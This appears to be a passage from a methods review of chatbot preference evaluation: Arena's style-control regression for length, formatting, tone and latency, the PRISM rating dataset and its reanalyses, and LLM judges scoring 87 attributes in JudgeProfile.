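How much longer a response must be to gain one unit depends on what "normalize" means, which LMSYS doesn't define in its post. If normalizing leaves the ratio unchanged, z equals the ratio and can't exceed 1. A response twice as long as its rival has a ratio of 0.33, so it would gain only about 14 points and win 52% of the time, and length alone could not raise that above 56%. "Normalize" more likely means dividing by the standard deviation of the ratio over all votes. This is the usual way to make coefficients comparable, which LMSYS says requires proper normalisation. One unit is then a typical difference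 in length. If the standard deviation were 0.3, a response twice as long would gain about 48 points and win 57% of the time, and the longest responses could gain over 140. The 43 points can therefore be quoted as the gain per unit, but not as the gain from a particular number of extra words.

### Which chatbots moved

The controlled rating is the strength β from the regression with the style terms included. A chatbot that wins many votes with long, formatted responses gets a lower β than before, and one that wins despite short, plain responses gets a higher one. LMSYS published the effect on ranks for all prompts and for a subset of harder ones:

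| Model | All prompts, before | All prompts, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Of these six models, the two small, cheap ones fell furthest. Before the correction, GPT-4o-mini shared 6th place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which surprised many users. After it, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie for first on hard prompts. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B rises substantially, but it stays 6th overall and gains only one place on hard prompts.

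The formatting weights are tiny, but they affect ranks because the leading models' scores are close together. Claude 3 Opus moved from 16th to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone, and to 10th when it added the three formatting terms. Correcting for formatting alone put it 8th, probably because the formatting weights are larger when they also capture some of the effect of length. Its final rank therefore depends noticeably on which style terms the correction includes. On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 7th with either correction alone and to 11th with both.

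### Emoji, tone and waiting time

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the list of style terms to include the number of emoji and the tone of the response. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted each chatbot's responses into five tones, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. The weights were:

| Feature | Weight | Weight without length and formatting |
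|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length is still the dominant feature, with nearly the same weight as eight months earlier, and emoji make almost no difference. Cheerful responses do better than neutral ones, partly because they are longer or more heavily formatted. The gap between very positive and neutral responses shrinks from 0.088 to 0.054 when the regression includes length and formatting. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking under this correction, and Claude 3.7 rose.

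Chen and colleagues also counted how often each tone beat each other tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 98 rating points. The regression weights put the two tones only about 9 points apart if the tone terms are yes-or-no columns, and rescaling the columns is unlikely to explain the large difference between these estimates. Most of the raw advantage must come from other differences between the responses, such as their length and which chatbots wrote them.

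Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, launched a rival ranking in September 2025. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company collects comparisons during ordinary conversations on its own chat application. Users talking to one model occasionally see a second response from another, with both names hidden, and choose left, right, both good or both bad. The regression has terms for length, formatting, loading time, the side of the screen and the model that the user was already talking to. Unlike LMSYS, Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens for length.

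The left-hand response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the right-hand one, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These raw win rates do not control for which models were compared. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led the uncorrected ranking, so some of the difference may be due to the quality of those models. In the corrected ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to 4th and GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

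People also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of thoroughness, but says unobserved factors could explain the correlation instead. An obvious candidate is extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude models with extended thinking are slower than the same models without it, but beat them on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If thinking makes responses both slower and better, this correction also removes some of the credit for being better.

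### When length carries substance

The same problem affects length, where it is the most serious weakness of style control. The style terms can only separate a chatbot's strength from its wordiness if the length differences vary. If A and B were the only chatbots and A's responses were always one unit longer, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether A won because it was stronger or wordier. Real length differences do vary, so the regression estimates the weight on length from how a chatbot's results change when it writes more than it usually does against a given opponent.

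But a chatbot may write more than usual because it has more to say. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. Suppose voters don't care about length, they prefer complete answers to incomplete ones 73% of the time, and complete answers are always one unit longer. Chatbot A gives a complete answer to 80% of prompts and chatbot B to 20%. A should then beat B in 64% of votes, a lead of 99 points. If we add length to the regression, it predicts every vote as well as completeness would, so length gets a weight of 1 and A and B get the same strength. Style control removes A's whole lead, even though voters never rewarded length itself.

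This is an extreme case, since some long responses are padded, and the regression also omits substance that doesn't change the length. But it shows the direction of the error. If longer responses tend to be better in ways the regression has no term for, the weight on length is too high, and the corrected ranking undervalues chatbots whose responses are longer because they contain more information.

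LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said it looked forward to randomised trials on the effects of length and formatting. Eight months later, Chen and colleagues also called their analysis observational and warned that a positive tone might be correlated with better answers. In a randomised trial, researchers would pad or reformat a response without changing its content, then randomly choose which version each voter sees. The RM-Bench comparisons of concise and wordy responses come close to this design, but the judges were reward models rather than people. The results differed greatly between two models trained on different groups' choices, so a trial on one group of voters might not show how much weight another group gives to style.

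Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The operators found that these votes favoured the response on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation, so they added a term for each to the regression. If chance decides which model appears on the left, better models don't appear there more often, and the weight on position measures the effect of position alone. We can't assume the same of the weight on length, because length isn't randomly assigned.

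### One weight for every prompt

Even a correct average weight may be wrong for most votes. The formula has no interaction between length and prompt, so it gives length the same weight whether the user asks for a story or a yes-or-no answer. If length matters a lot for some prompts and not at all for others, the correction is too small for the first group and too large for the second. A chatbot that writes short answers to prompts where length doesn't affect votes would gain up to 43 points for each unit by which its answers are shorter, even though their length lost it no votes.

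The operators' data contain signs of such interactions. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style had different effects in its Search Arena, where chatbots answer using web results, and it used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for that ranking while it studied the difference. LMArena reported that the style weights for ordinary chat were fairly stable over time, and it also estimates them separately for different kinds of prompt. Stability over time is not evidence that a weight is the same for every prompt, because a fixed mixture of prompts would produce a stable average even if the weights differed between prompts.

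The effect of tone clearly depends on the prompt. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them and are disappointed by a polite refusal. The regression gives a very negative tone a weight close to zero, which probably averages a large advantage on such requests and a large disadvantage on everything else. Yet on average a single strength per tone fits the counts well. Positive beat neutral 59% of the time and very positive beat positive 55% of the time, so very positive should beat neutral 63% of the time, and the observed figure was 64%. An additive model can therefore pass this kind of check even though its weights are wrong for identifiable groups of prompts.

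In a blog post, Liu (2026) tested whether the weight on length depends on which models are competing. He used about 98,000 votes from LMArena's released data and fitted a logistic regression on 11 features of the text, such as word count, bold passages and hedging phrases, with no term for the models' strengths. The regression reached an AUC, the measure that Movva and colleagues used, of 0.656. Liu then grouped the votes by the gap between the two models' overall win rates. When the models were within five percentage points of each other, the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and the AUC fell to 0.585.

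The drop suggests that much of the apparent effect of word count comes from stronger models writing more. LMSYS's regression largely avoids this problem because it includes model strengths. Liu concludes that among evenly matched models "formatting decides the winner", but that is an overstatement, since an AUC of 0.585 means the features predict the winner only somewhat better than chance. The post's figures also don't show whether voters like formatting or better answers tend to have more paragraphs. Liu found that bullet points slightly lowered a response's chance of winning, whereas lists had a small positive weight in LMSYS's regression. Estimates this small easily change sign when the other terms in the regression change.

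### A bias to remove, or part of what people want?

Style control assumes that length and formatting are not part of what the ranking should measure. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison, is partly a matter of interpretation. Regression cannot determine which factors are confounders. The formula would work just as well with a term for factual accuracy, and the corrected strengths would then measure how good a chatbot is apart from its accuracy.

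The argument for removing style is that developers can easily change it without improving anything else. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in the ranking that differed from the one it had released to the public. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quotes Chatbot Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This version of Llama 4 was one of the models that fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues corrected for tone and emoji. An uncorrected ranking encourages developers to train chatbots to write longer and more cheerful responses, whether or not these are more useful.

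A model's style can also depend on how it is accessed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown when Scale AI requested responses through OpenAI's API, and Scale AI showed users the responses unchanged. Correcting for formatting moved o3 from 9th to 5th. The lower rank would mislead a company deciding whether to build a product on o3, because the company can instruct the model to format its output.

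However, voters can have good reasons to prefer a response for its style. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a beginner may need a longer explanation. LMSYS notes that for people "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". LMArena has since described tone, formatting and emotional resonance, along with helpfulness, as components of human preference rather than distortions of it. Chiang and colleagues chose overall votes partly to avoid setting criteria for everyone, and style control brings back some of that difficulty, because somebody has to decide which criteria should not count.

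The two sides partly want answers to different questions. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to cares about the whole experience, and the plain ranking fairly summarizes how voters felt about it. Someone who wants to know which model knows more, or who will feed its output to another program, doesn't want the ranking to reflect votes won by headers. The hardest cases are those where voters may have taken a long, confident answer as a sign of knowledge, just as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive responses. Such a preference is real, but the voter would probably give it up on learning the facts. Correcting for length removes these votes along with votes for useful detail, because the two look alike in the data.

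Arena's public dataset of past leaderboards has separate rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document prompts. The style-controlled ranking was secondary at first. In a copy of the early-2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, it is in the second column, and Grok-3 ranks 1st without style control and 3rd with it. Style control now appears to be the default for text. Arena's note about Search Arena would make little sense unless other rankings already used style control by default, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. Arena has also stopped letting models share ranks, and now gives each model its own rank alongside the range of ranks that the uncertainty in the ratings allows.

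### One ranking for every voter

Both versions also assign each chatbot a single strength for all voters. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested how well this describes individual voters. They took a public set of Chatbot Arena votes, selected the 115 of its 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times, and ranked the models separately for each. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it a little after each vote.

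Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users' preferences differ fundamentally from the crowd's. The users probably do differ, as the Community Alignment annotators did over paragraphs and bullet points, but an average of 0.04 is too low to take at face value. Users submitted 59 different prompts on average, and the data cover 20 models, so each model appears in only about six of a typical user's votes. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so personal rankings would differ widely by chance even if all 115 users had identical tastes. The two methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the methods. The most plausible reason is that Bradley-Terry strengths are very unstable when each is estimated from so few votes.

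Gârbacea and colleagues instead interpret the gap as evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. Splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two halves produce similar rankings could help decide between these interpretations. If a user's two rankings agreed with each other no better than with the crowd's, the low correlations would be weak evidence that users' tastes differ.

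## Stated priorities, perceived attributes and ratings in the PRISM dataset

Unlike Chatbot Arena, the PRISM dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from a chatbot. Most of them then rated responses and explained their choices. Researchers can therefore compare the priorities people state beforehand, the reasons they give afterwards, and the weights a regression estimates from their ratings.

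### What participants did

The participants were crowdworkers who took part in November and December 2023. Before seeing any responses, they used sliders to show how far they agreed that various attributes are important in a language model. Kirk and colleagues recorded the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the seven attributes that came up again later:

| Attribute | Meaning in the survey | Average importance | Standard deviation |
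|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpful and relevant to my requests | 89.4 | 14.4 |
| Factuality | Factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| Fluency | Well-written and coherent | 86.7 | 16.3 |
| Safety | Safe, with no risk of harm to anyone | 80.2 | 25.2 |
| Diversity | Covers several viewpoints | 75.7 | 20.0 |
| Creativity | Creative and inspiring | 69.6 | 22.1 |
| Values | Reflects my values or culture | 54.3 | 26.3 |

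Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about a controversial topic. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. Afterwards the participant used sliders to rate how well that model's first answer did on each of the seven attributes, and then how much each attribute had mattered in choosing that answer over the others.

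Kirk and colleagues averaged each person's reasons over all their conversations and found that these averages correlated only weakly with the person's survey answers. The researchers suggest that people may find it hard to describe their preferences in the abstract, or that someone who cares about safety may never have had a conversation where it mattered. Most people also rated helpfulness and factuality near the top of the survey scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.

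The reasons correlated strongly with the performance ratings, except for safety. Someone who thought the chosen answer was well-written usually also named good writing as a reason for choosing it. This correlation is weak evidence about what caused the preference, because participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, the questions had nearly the same wording, and both sets asked only about the answer participants already preferred.

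### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Kirk and colleagues also regressed the ratings on simple features of the text, such as length and refusal phrases, and explained only 6% of the variance. Their regression pooled all the ratings, so it had to contend with generous raters, difficult prompts and strong models, none of which it included. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, instead compared answers to the same prompt. They took 29,347 first answers from 1,396 participants and fitted

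rating = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + m + p

where c is a constant for the conversation, m a constant for the model that wrote the answer, and p a constant for its position on the screen. Each x is a feature of the text. The conversation constant absorbs everything the answers have in common, including the prompt and how generous the rater was. The model constant does the same job as the strengths in LMSYS's style-controlled ranking, so length gets no credit just because good models tend to write more.

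Seven of the features are text proxies, meaning simple measurements intended to stand in for the seven surveyed attributes. The other five are features that the survey never mentioned. Chen and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation within conversations, so each weight is the number of rating points that go with a one-standard-deviation increase:

| Feature | Measured by | Surveyed attribute | Weight |
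|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusal language | Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Number of formatted lines | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Lack of repetition, cut-off endings and similar defects | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Personal similarity | Similarity to the participant's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
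| Viewpoint markers | Phrases like "on the other hand" | Diversity | 0.65 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a word list | None | 0.19 |
| Validation | Phrases like "great question" | None | 0.09 |
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Caution markers | Warnings and caveats | Safety | 0.05 |

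An answer that is one standard deviation longer than another but one standard deviation less relevant should therefore score 5.56 − 3.69 = 1.87 points higher. Length has the largest weight even though Kirk and colleagues told every model to write about 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. The median answer had 57 words. As with style control, we can't tell whether people liked the extra words or what those words contained, because length was not randomized.

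A weight per standard deviation can make a rare feature look unimportant. Most answers contain no refusal, so a refusal is probably several standard deviations from the average and lowers the rating by much more than 2.14 points. In the simpler regression by Kirk and colleagues, a refusal phrase lowered the rating by about 9 points.

The weight of 0.05 on caution markers doesn't show that participants were indifferent to safety, because caution markers had almost no association with how safe people thought an answer was (−0.01 on a standardised scale). Chen and colleagues found this by checking each proxy against the participants' own performance ratings. A warning may be sensible in an answer about medicines and irritating in one about cooking. Only coherence and viewpoint markers clearly tracked the attributes they stood for. Length predicted perceived factuality better than informational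 density did, perhaps because the survey item combined "factual" with "informative". None of the twelve features measures whether an answer is true, so these weights can't be compared with the large weight on correctness in HelpSteer.

The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position together explain 19.5% of the variance in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raises this to 22.6%, and then adding the five features not named in the survey raises it to 25.6%. The five features add about as much (3.0 points) as the proxies do (3.1 points).

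About three-quarters of the variance is still unexplained, and inconsistent use of the sliders is probably not the main reason. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant rated identical answers to the same prompt, usually side by side. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, while the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. People might be less consistent if they rated the same answers on different days, but much of the unexplained variance must come from things the features don't measure, such as accuracy or whether the participant agreed with the answer.

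### Weights that change with the prompt

Chen and colleagues then let the weights vary with the prompt. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. It was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in conversations that could be on any subject. On controversial topics, the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller and the weight on relevance was 1.43 points lower. The weight on lists and headings didn't change significantly.

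These figures are differences between types of conversation. If we treat the overall weights in the table above as averages over the three types, we can estimate the weights for each:

| Feature | Any subject | Personal values | Controversial topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Relevance | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal language | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The estimates are rough, and the differences between the first two columns for relevance and refusal language are within the margin of error. The pattern is still plausible, because a controversial question has several sides, which take more words to cover, and a user who asks a chatbot about abortion may expect it to say that it has no personal opinions.

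This violates preferential independence because the trade-off between length and relevance depends on the prompt. Suppose answer A is one standard deviation longer than answer B and 1.5 standard deviations less relevant. On an ordinary subject, A's expected score minus B's is about 4.8 − 1.5 × 4.3 = −1.7 points, so B wins. On a controversial topic, the difference is about 6.4 − 1.5 × 2.9 = 2.1 points, so A wins. As in the polish example, no change of scale can remove this reversal. Some of the change may come from the relevance proxy, since it counts an evasive answer as relevant if the answer repeats the words of the question, and evasive answers are probably more common on controversial topics.

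### What a more flexible model gains

Chen and colleagues also compared methods for predicting preferences. For participants with at least four conversations, they held out one conversation at a time and measured pairwise accuracy. A weighted sum of the features, with constants for the model and position, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly.

Gradient-boosted trees did 1.11 points better. A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer has more than 60 words and then whether it contains a refusal. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Because the effect of one question can depend on the answer to another, trees can represent interactions that no one specified in advance.

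Part of the trees' 1.11-point advantage comes from their training objective rather than their flexibility. Chen and colleagues fitted the weighted sum to the ratings but trained the trees to predict which of two answers had the higher rating. When they also trained a weighted sum on pairs, using logistic regression, its accuracy was 0.35 points higher. The trees were still 0.76 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.10.

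The 0.76 points include gains from curvature as well as interactions. For example, if extra words help only up to a certain length, a tree can represent this by splitting on length twice, but an additive model could do the same with a curve for length. Trees with only one split each can represent curves but not interactions, so comparing them with the full trees would show how much of the gain comes from interactions. Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

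0.76 points is fewer than one pair in a hundred. Interactions could still matter, because the weight on length can differ by a third between types of conversation while the longer answer still wins most of the time. The trees can also find interactions only among the features they are given. For example, if participants liked confident wording only in correct answers, the trees could not detect this, because no feature records correctness.

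### Stated priorities and fitted weights

To find out whether people reward what they say they value, Chen and colleagues let each weight depend on the participant's survey answers:

weight on attribute k for participant i = βₖ + γₖ × (importance that i gave to k)

Importance is measured relative to each person's other answers, because some people put every slider near the top. A positive γ means that people who say an attribute matters more to them also reward it more. With the text proxies, the average γ over the seven attributes was 0.09 (standard error 0.08), so there was no clear link.

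But the proxies measured the attributes badly, so Chen and colleagues tried two other measures. One combined all twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted perceived performance on the attribute. The other ignored the text and used other participants' average ratings of how the model that wrote the answer performed on that attribute. When they fitted all three measures together, the average γ was 0.00 for the proxies, 0.33 for the combined features and 0.85 for the ratings by others. When they matched each priority with ratings for a different attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06.

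People who prioritise safety therefore seem to give higher ratings to models that other people find safe. The effect is small compared with the weight of 5.56 on length. It is also hard to separate from general quality, because ratings on the different attributes correlate at 0.92 on average across the 21 models. The average γ falls to 0.29 once general quality is removed. These measures are also averaged over many raters, which makes them more reliable than any feature of a single text and may explain part of their advantage.

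Chen and colleagues used word patterns to find requests for shorter or longer answers in the open comments that participants wrote after each conversation. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. In the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length a weight of about zero. The link remained when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Relative priorities from the survey, however, didn't predict the weight on length. The word patterns missed about four in five of the requests that a human reader found, so the true link could be stronger or weaker.

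The reasons people gave followed a similar pattern to the survey answers. Reasons had a standardised association of 0.55 with perceived performance on the same attribute, compared with 0.03 for length and 0.01 for the matching text proxy. Someone who chose a longer answer may sincerely report choosing it because it was informative. A developer who wants to know whether length influences ratings has to measure length, since people will not mention it in their reasons.

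### Differences between people

Averages conceal much of the variation in participants' tastes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a language model to summarise the preferences of two groups of PRISM participants as written principles. One group's principles strongly favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail. Neither set predicted the other group's choices well.

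Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weights vary between individuals, using a model that separates stable differences between people from changes between one person's conversations. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The weights on four other features, including refusal language and coherence, also differed stably between people. But a person's weight on length varied as much between conversations as it did between people, and the result from a second method with fewer assumptions was consistent with no stable differences in that weight.

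Even if the differences are real, six conversations are too few to measure them. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated participants with real differences of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low, so the result is compatible with stable tastes. Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 observations per attribute would require at least 180 ratings for twelve attributes, but the average participant supplied 21. *Drift* (2025), which tests a method for personalising language models, uses PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark because no participant contributed enough data to build a reliable reward model for them.

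Personal information added almost nothing to prediction accuracy. Individual weights lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, survey priorities by 0.23 and demographics by 0.55. The largest gain, 0.13 points, came from the written requests, and its interval only just excluded zero. All these changes are smaller than the 1.11-point gain from switching to boosted trees, which used no personal information.

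### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether training a model on personal data helps. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The baseline was Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta. The researchers had trained one copy of it on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another on the same ratings with a learned code for each participant, so that it could adapt to the individual. The fourth model received a written description of the participant instead of this training.

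On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the baseline, the individual model 5.8 points above it, and the model with the written description 3.6 points below it. Pooled training thus achieved about three-quarters of the gain from individual training. Changing tastes are unlikely to explain the small difference between the pooled and individual models, because 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about their ideal chatbot still reflected their preferences. People may mostly want the same things, or a few conversations per person may have been too little to learn from, as the reanalysis suggests.

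Kirk and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of attribute scores to these ratings, with a language model scoring each attribute from 1 to 10. With length held fixed, one extra point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, sycophancy with 2.3 and relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) with 1.1. Training on the PRISM ratings had raised the three scores by 0.46, 0.50 and 0.63 points. Multiplying these increases by the weights gives about 4 rating points, compared with a gap of about 7 between the two trained models and the two untrained ones. The remainder includes the effect of the trained models' longer answers. The weights may include the effects of other qualities that go with these attributes.

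Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, so the agreement between their ratings and rankings gives a rough estimate of the noise ceiling. The two had the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, and their average rank correlation of 0.57 implies that they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. People were probably more consistent in the original study, where the 21 models differed more from one another. The weighted sum's 65.8% accuracy is therefore well below what a model could reach, and boosted trees closed only a small part of the gap. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from information missing from the twelve text features and the model's identity, such as whether the answer was right.

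## Language model judges that score one attribute at a time

The text features in the PRISM reanalysis did not record whether an answer was right. A researcher can ask a language model to judge that, and developers already use language models in place of people to compare or grade responses. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language model judges compare pairs of responses on 87 separate attributes and pick an overall winner. They then fitted weights to each judge's choices, much as Go and colleagues did with human choices in their compositional preference models. The weighted sums predicted the judges' own choices about 82% of the time.

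### 87 questions about each pair

The 50,013 pairs come from 17 public datasets, including HelpSteer2, HH-RLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena. The judges range from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. For each attribute, such as factual accuracy, verbosity, humour or warmth, the judge picked the response that had more of it, not the one that was better for it. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute in a separate request and repeated each request with the responses in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

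An attribute's score d is 1 if the judge named response A in both orders and −1 if it named B in both. It is 0 if the answer changed with the order or the judge didn't name either response. The fitted model is the usual logistic regression, in which D is the weighted sum of these scores plus a constant for any general tendency to answer A. The scores don't measure the size of a difference, so a response slightly longer than its rival counts the same as one ten times longer. Cao and colleagues also asked the judges for magnitudes but did not analyse them.

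### How well the sum imitates a judge

Cao and colleagues left the two smallest models out of this analysis because they picked the second response about 80% of the time, regardless of which response came second. For the other 19 judges, the weighted sum predicted an average of 82.2% of choices in pairs held out from fitting, ranging from 71.8% to 87.0% depending on the judge. One judge picked the same winner as another about 77% of the time, so a judge's own weighted sum predicts its choices somewhat better than another judge's choices do.

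We can't tell how much better than 82% a more complicated model could do, because each judge gave its overall verdict only once, which leaves no way to estimate a noise ceiling. Some of the shortfall must come from unreliable attribute scores, because for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3% when Cao and colleagues replaced its own attribute scores with the majority view of the 19 judges.

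Averaged over all the judges, the majority's scores predicted a judge's choices 82.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the judge's own scores did. This is some evidence against a strong halo effect. If a judge's general impression of a response influenced its scores on separate attributes, its own scores should predict its choices clearly better than other judges' scores do. However, the majority's scores are less noisy, which could hide a modest halo effect.

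The judges weight the attributes differently. Two judges' weights on the 87 attributes correlate at 0.61 on average. In a simulation where all the judges had identical weights, estimation error lowered the correlation only to 0.94. With the majority's scores as inputs for every judge, Gemma 4 31B puts more weight on following instructions than on a correct final answer, and the older Gemma 3 27B puts more weight on empathy than on a correct final answer.

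These differences affect predictions less than one might expect. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute scores but replaced its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. Keeping the weights and replacing the attribute scores lowered it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues point out that the two replacements are not equally drastic, so we can't conclude that attribute scores matter several times more than weights. But the small loss from borrowed weights is what we would expect from Dawes's flat maximum, particularly with a list that includes detail level, depth, breadth, elaboration and informativeness as separate attributes.

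### Agreement on attributes, disagreement on winners

When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus" and conclude that judges mostly identify the same properties in responses but weight them differently.

That conclusion depends heavily on which comparisons Cao and colleagues counted. The 85.9% covers only those in which each judge named the same response in both orders. These made up 22% of the comparisons on pairs with different winners and were probably the easiest. When Cao and colleagues used only the first answer to each question, agreement on pairs with different winners fell to 69.5%. Across all pairs, judges then agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% of the time, so they agreed no more about attributes than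 about winners.

Agreement is also lowest on several of the attributes that matter most. Judges who picked different winners agreed on which response was more verbose 92.5% of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Average agreement was 76.8% for the quarter of attributes with the largest weights and 87.1% for the quarter with the smallest. Judges may therefore often pick different winners because they disagree about which answer is right.

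Different weights can still produce different winners. In one example, the judges compared two responses to a request for a home workout. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found response A more insightful, but 8 chose A overall and 11 chose B. Suppose one judge weights insight at 1 and specificity at 0.6, and another reverses those weights. D is 0.4 for the first judge and −0.4 for the second, so the first will probably pick A and the second B.

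Cao and colleagues looked for more cases like this by selecting pairs for which two judges each gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. A single weighted sum of those shared scores therefore cannot fully explain every judge's choices, but a separate weighted sum for each judge could. The judges may also have picked different winners because of attributes without consistent answers, the sizes of the differences, or chance. When Cao and colleagues required 40 shared attributes, the judges picked different winners in only 7.5% of cases, although pairs with so many clear differences are probably easier to judge overall.

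### Refitting the weights to other people's choices

A developer usually wants a judge to match people's choices rather than its own. Cao and colleagues therefore kept each judge's attribute scores and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, using three-quarters of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, averaged over the 21 judges and 17 datasets. In the nine datasets labeled by people, the average rose from 62.3% to 67.0%.

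The largest gain was on RM-Bench, the benchmark on which NVIDIA's reward models often preferred wordy wrong answers. Cao and colleagues used only the pairs in which the correct response is plain and the wrong one is elaborate, and agreement rose from 65.1% to 94.4%. The longer response is correct in only 3.8% of these pairs, so the new weights could score well by favouring the plainer response, without detecting any errors. The average gain over the other 16 datasets was 4.0 points.

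An attribute's weight can even change sign between datasets. Choosing the more verbose response matches the label 79% of the time in Nectar, which is labelled by AI, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. Fitting separate weights for each dataset accounts for this, but not for differences between prompts within a dataset.

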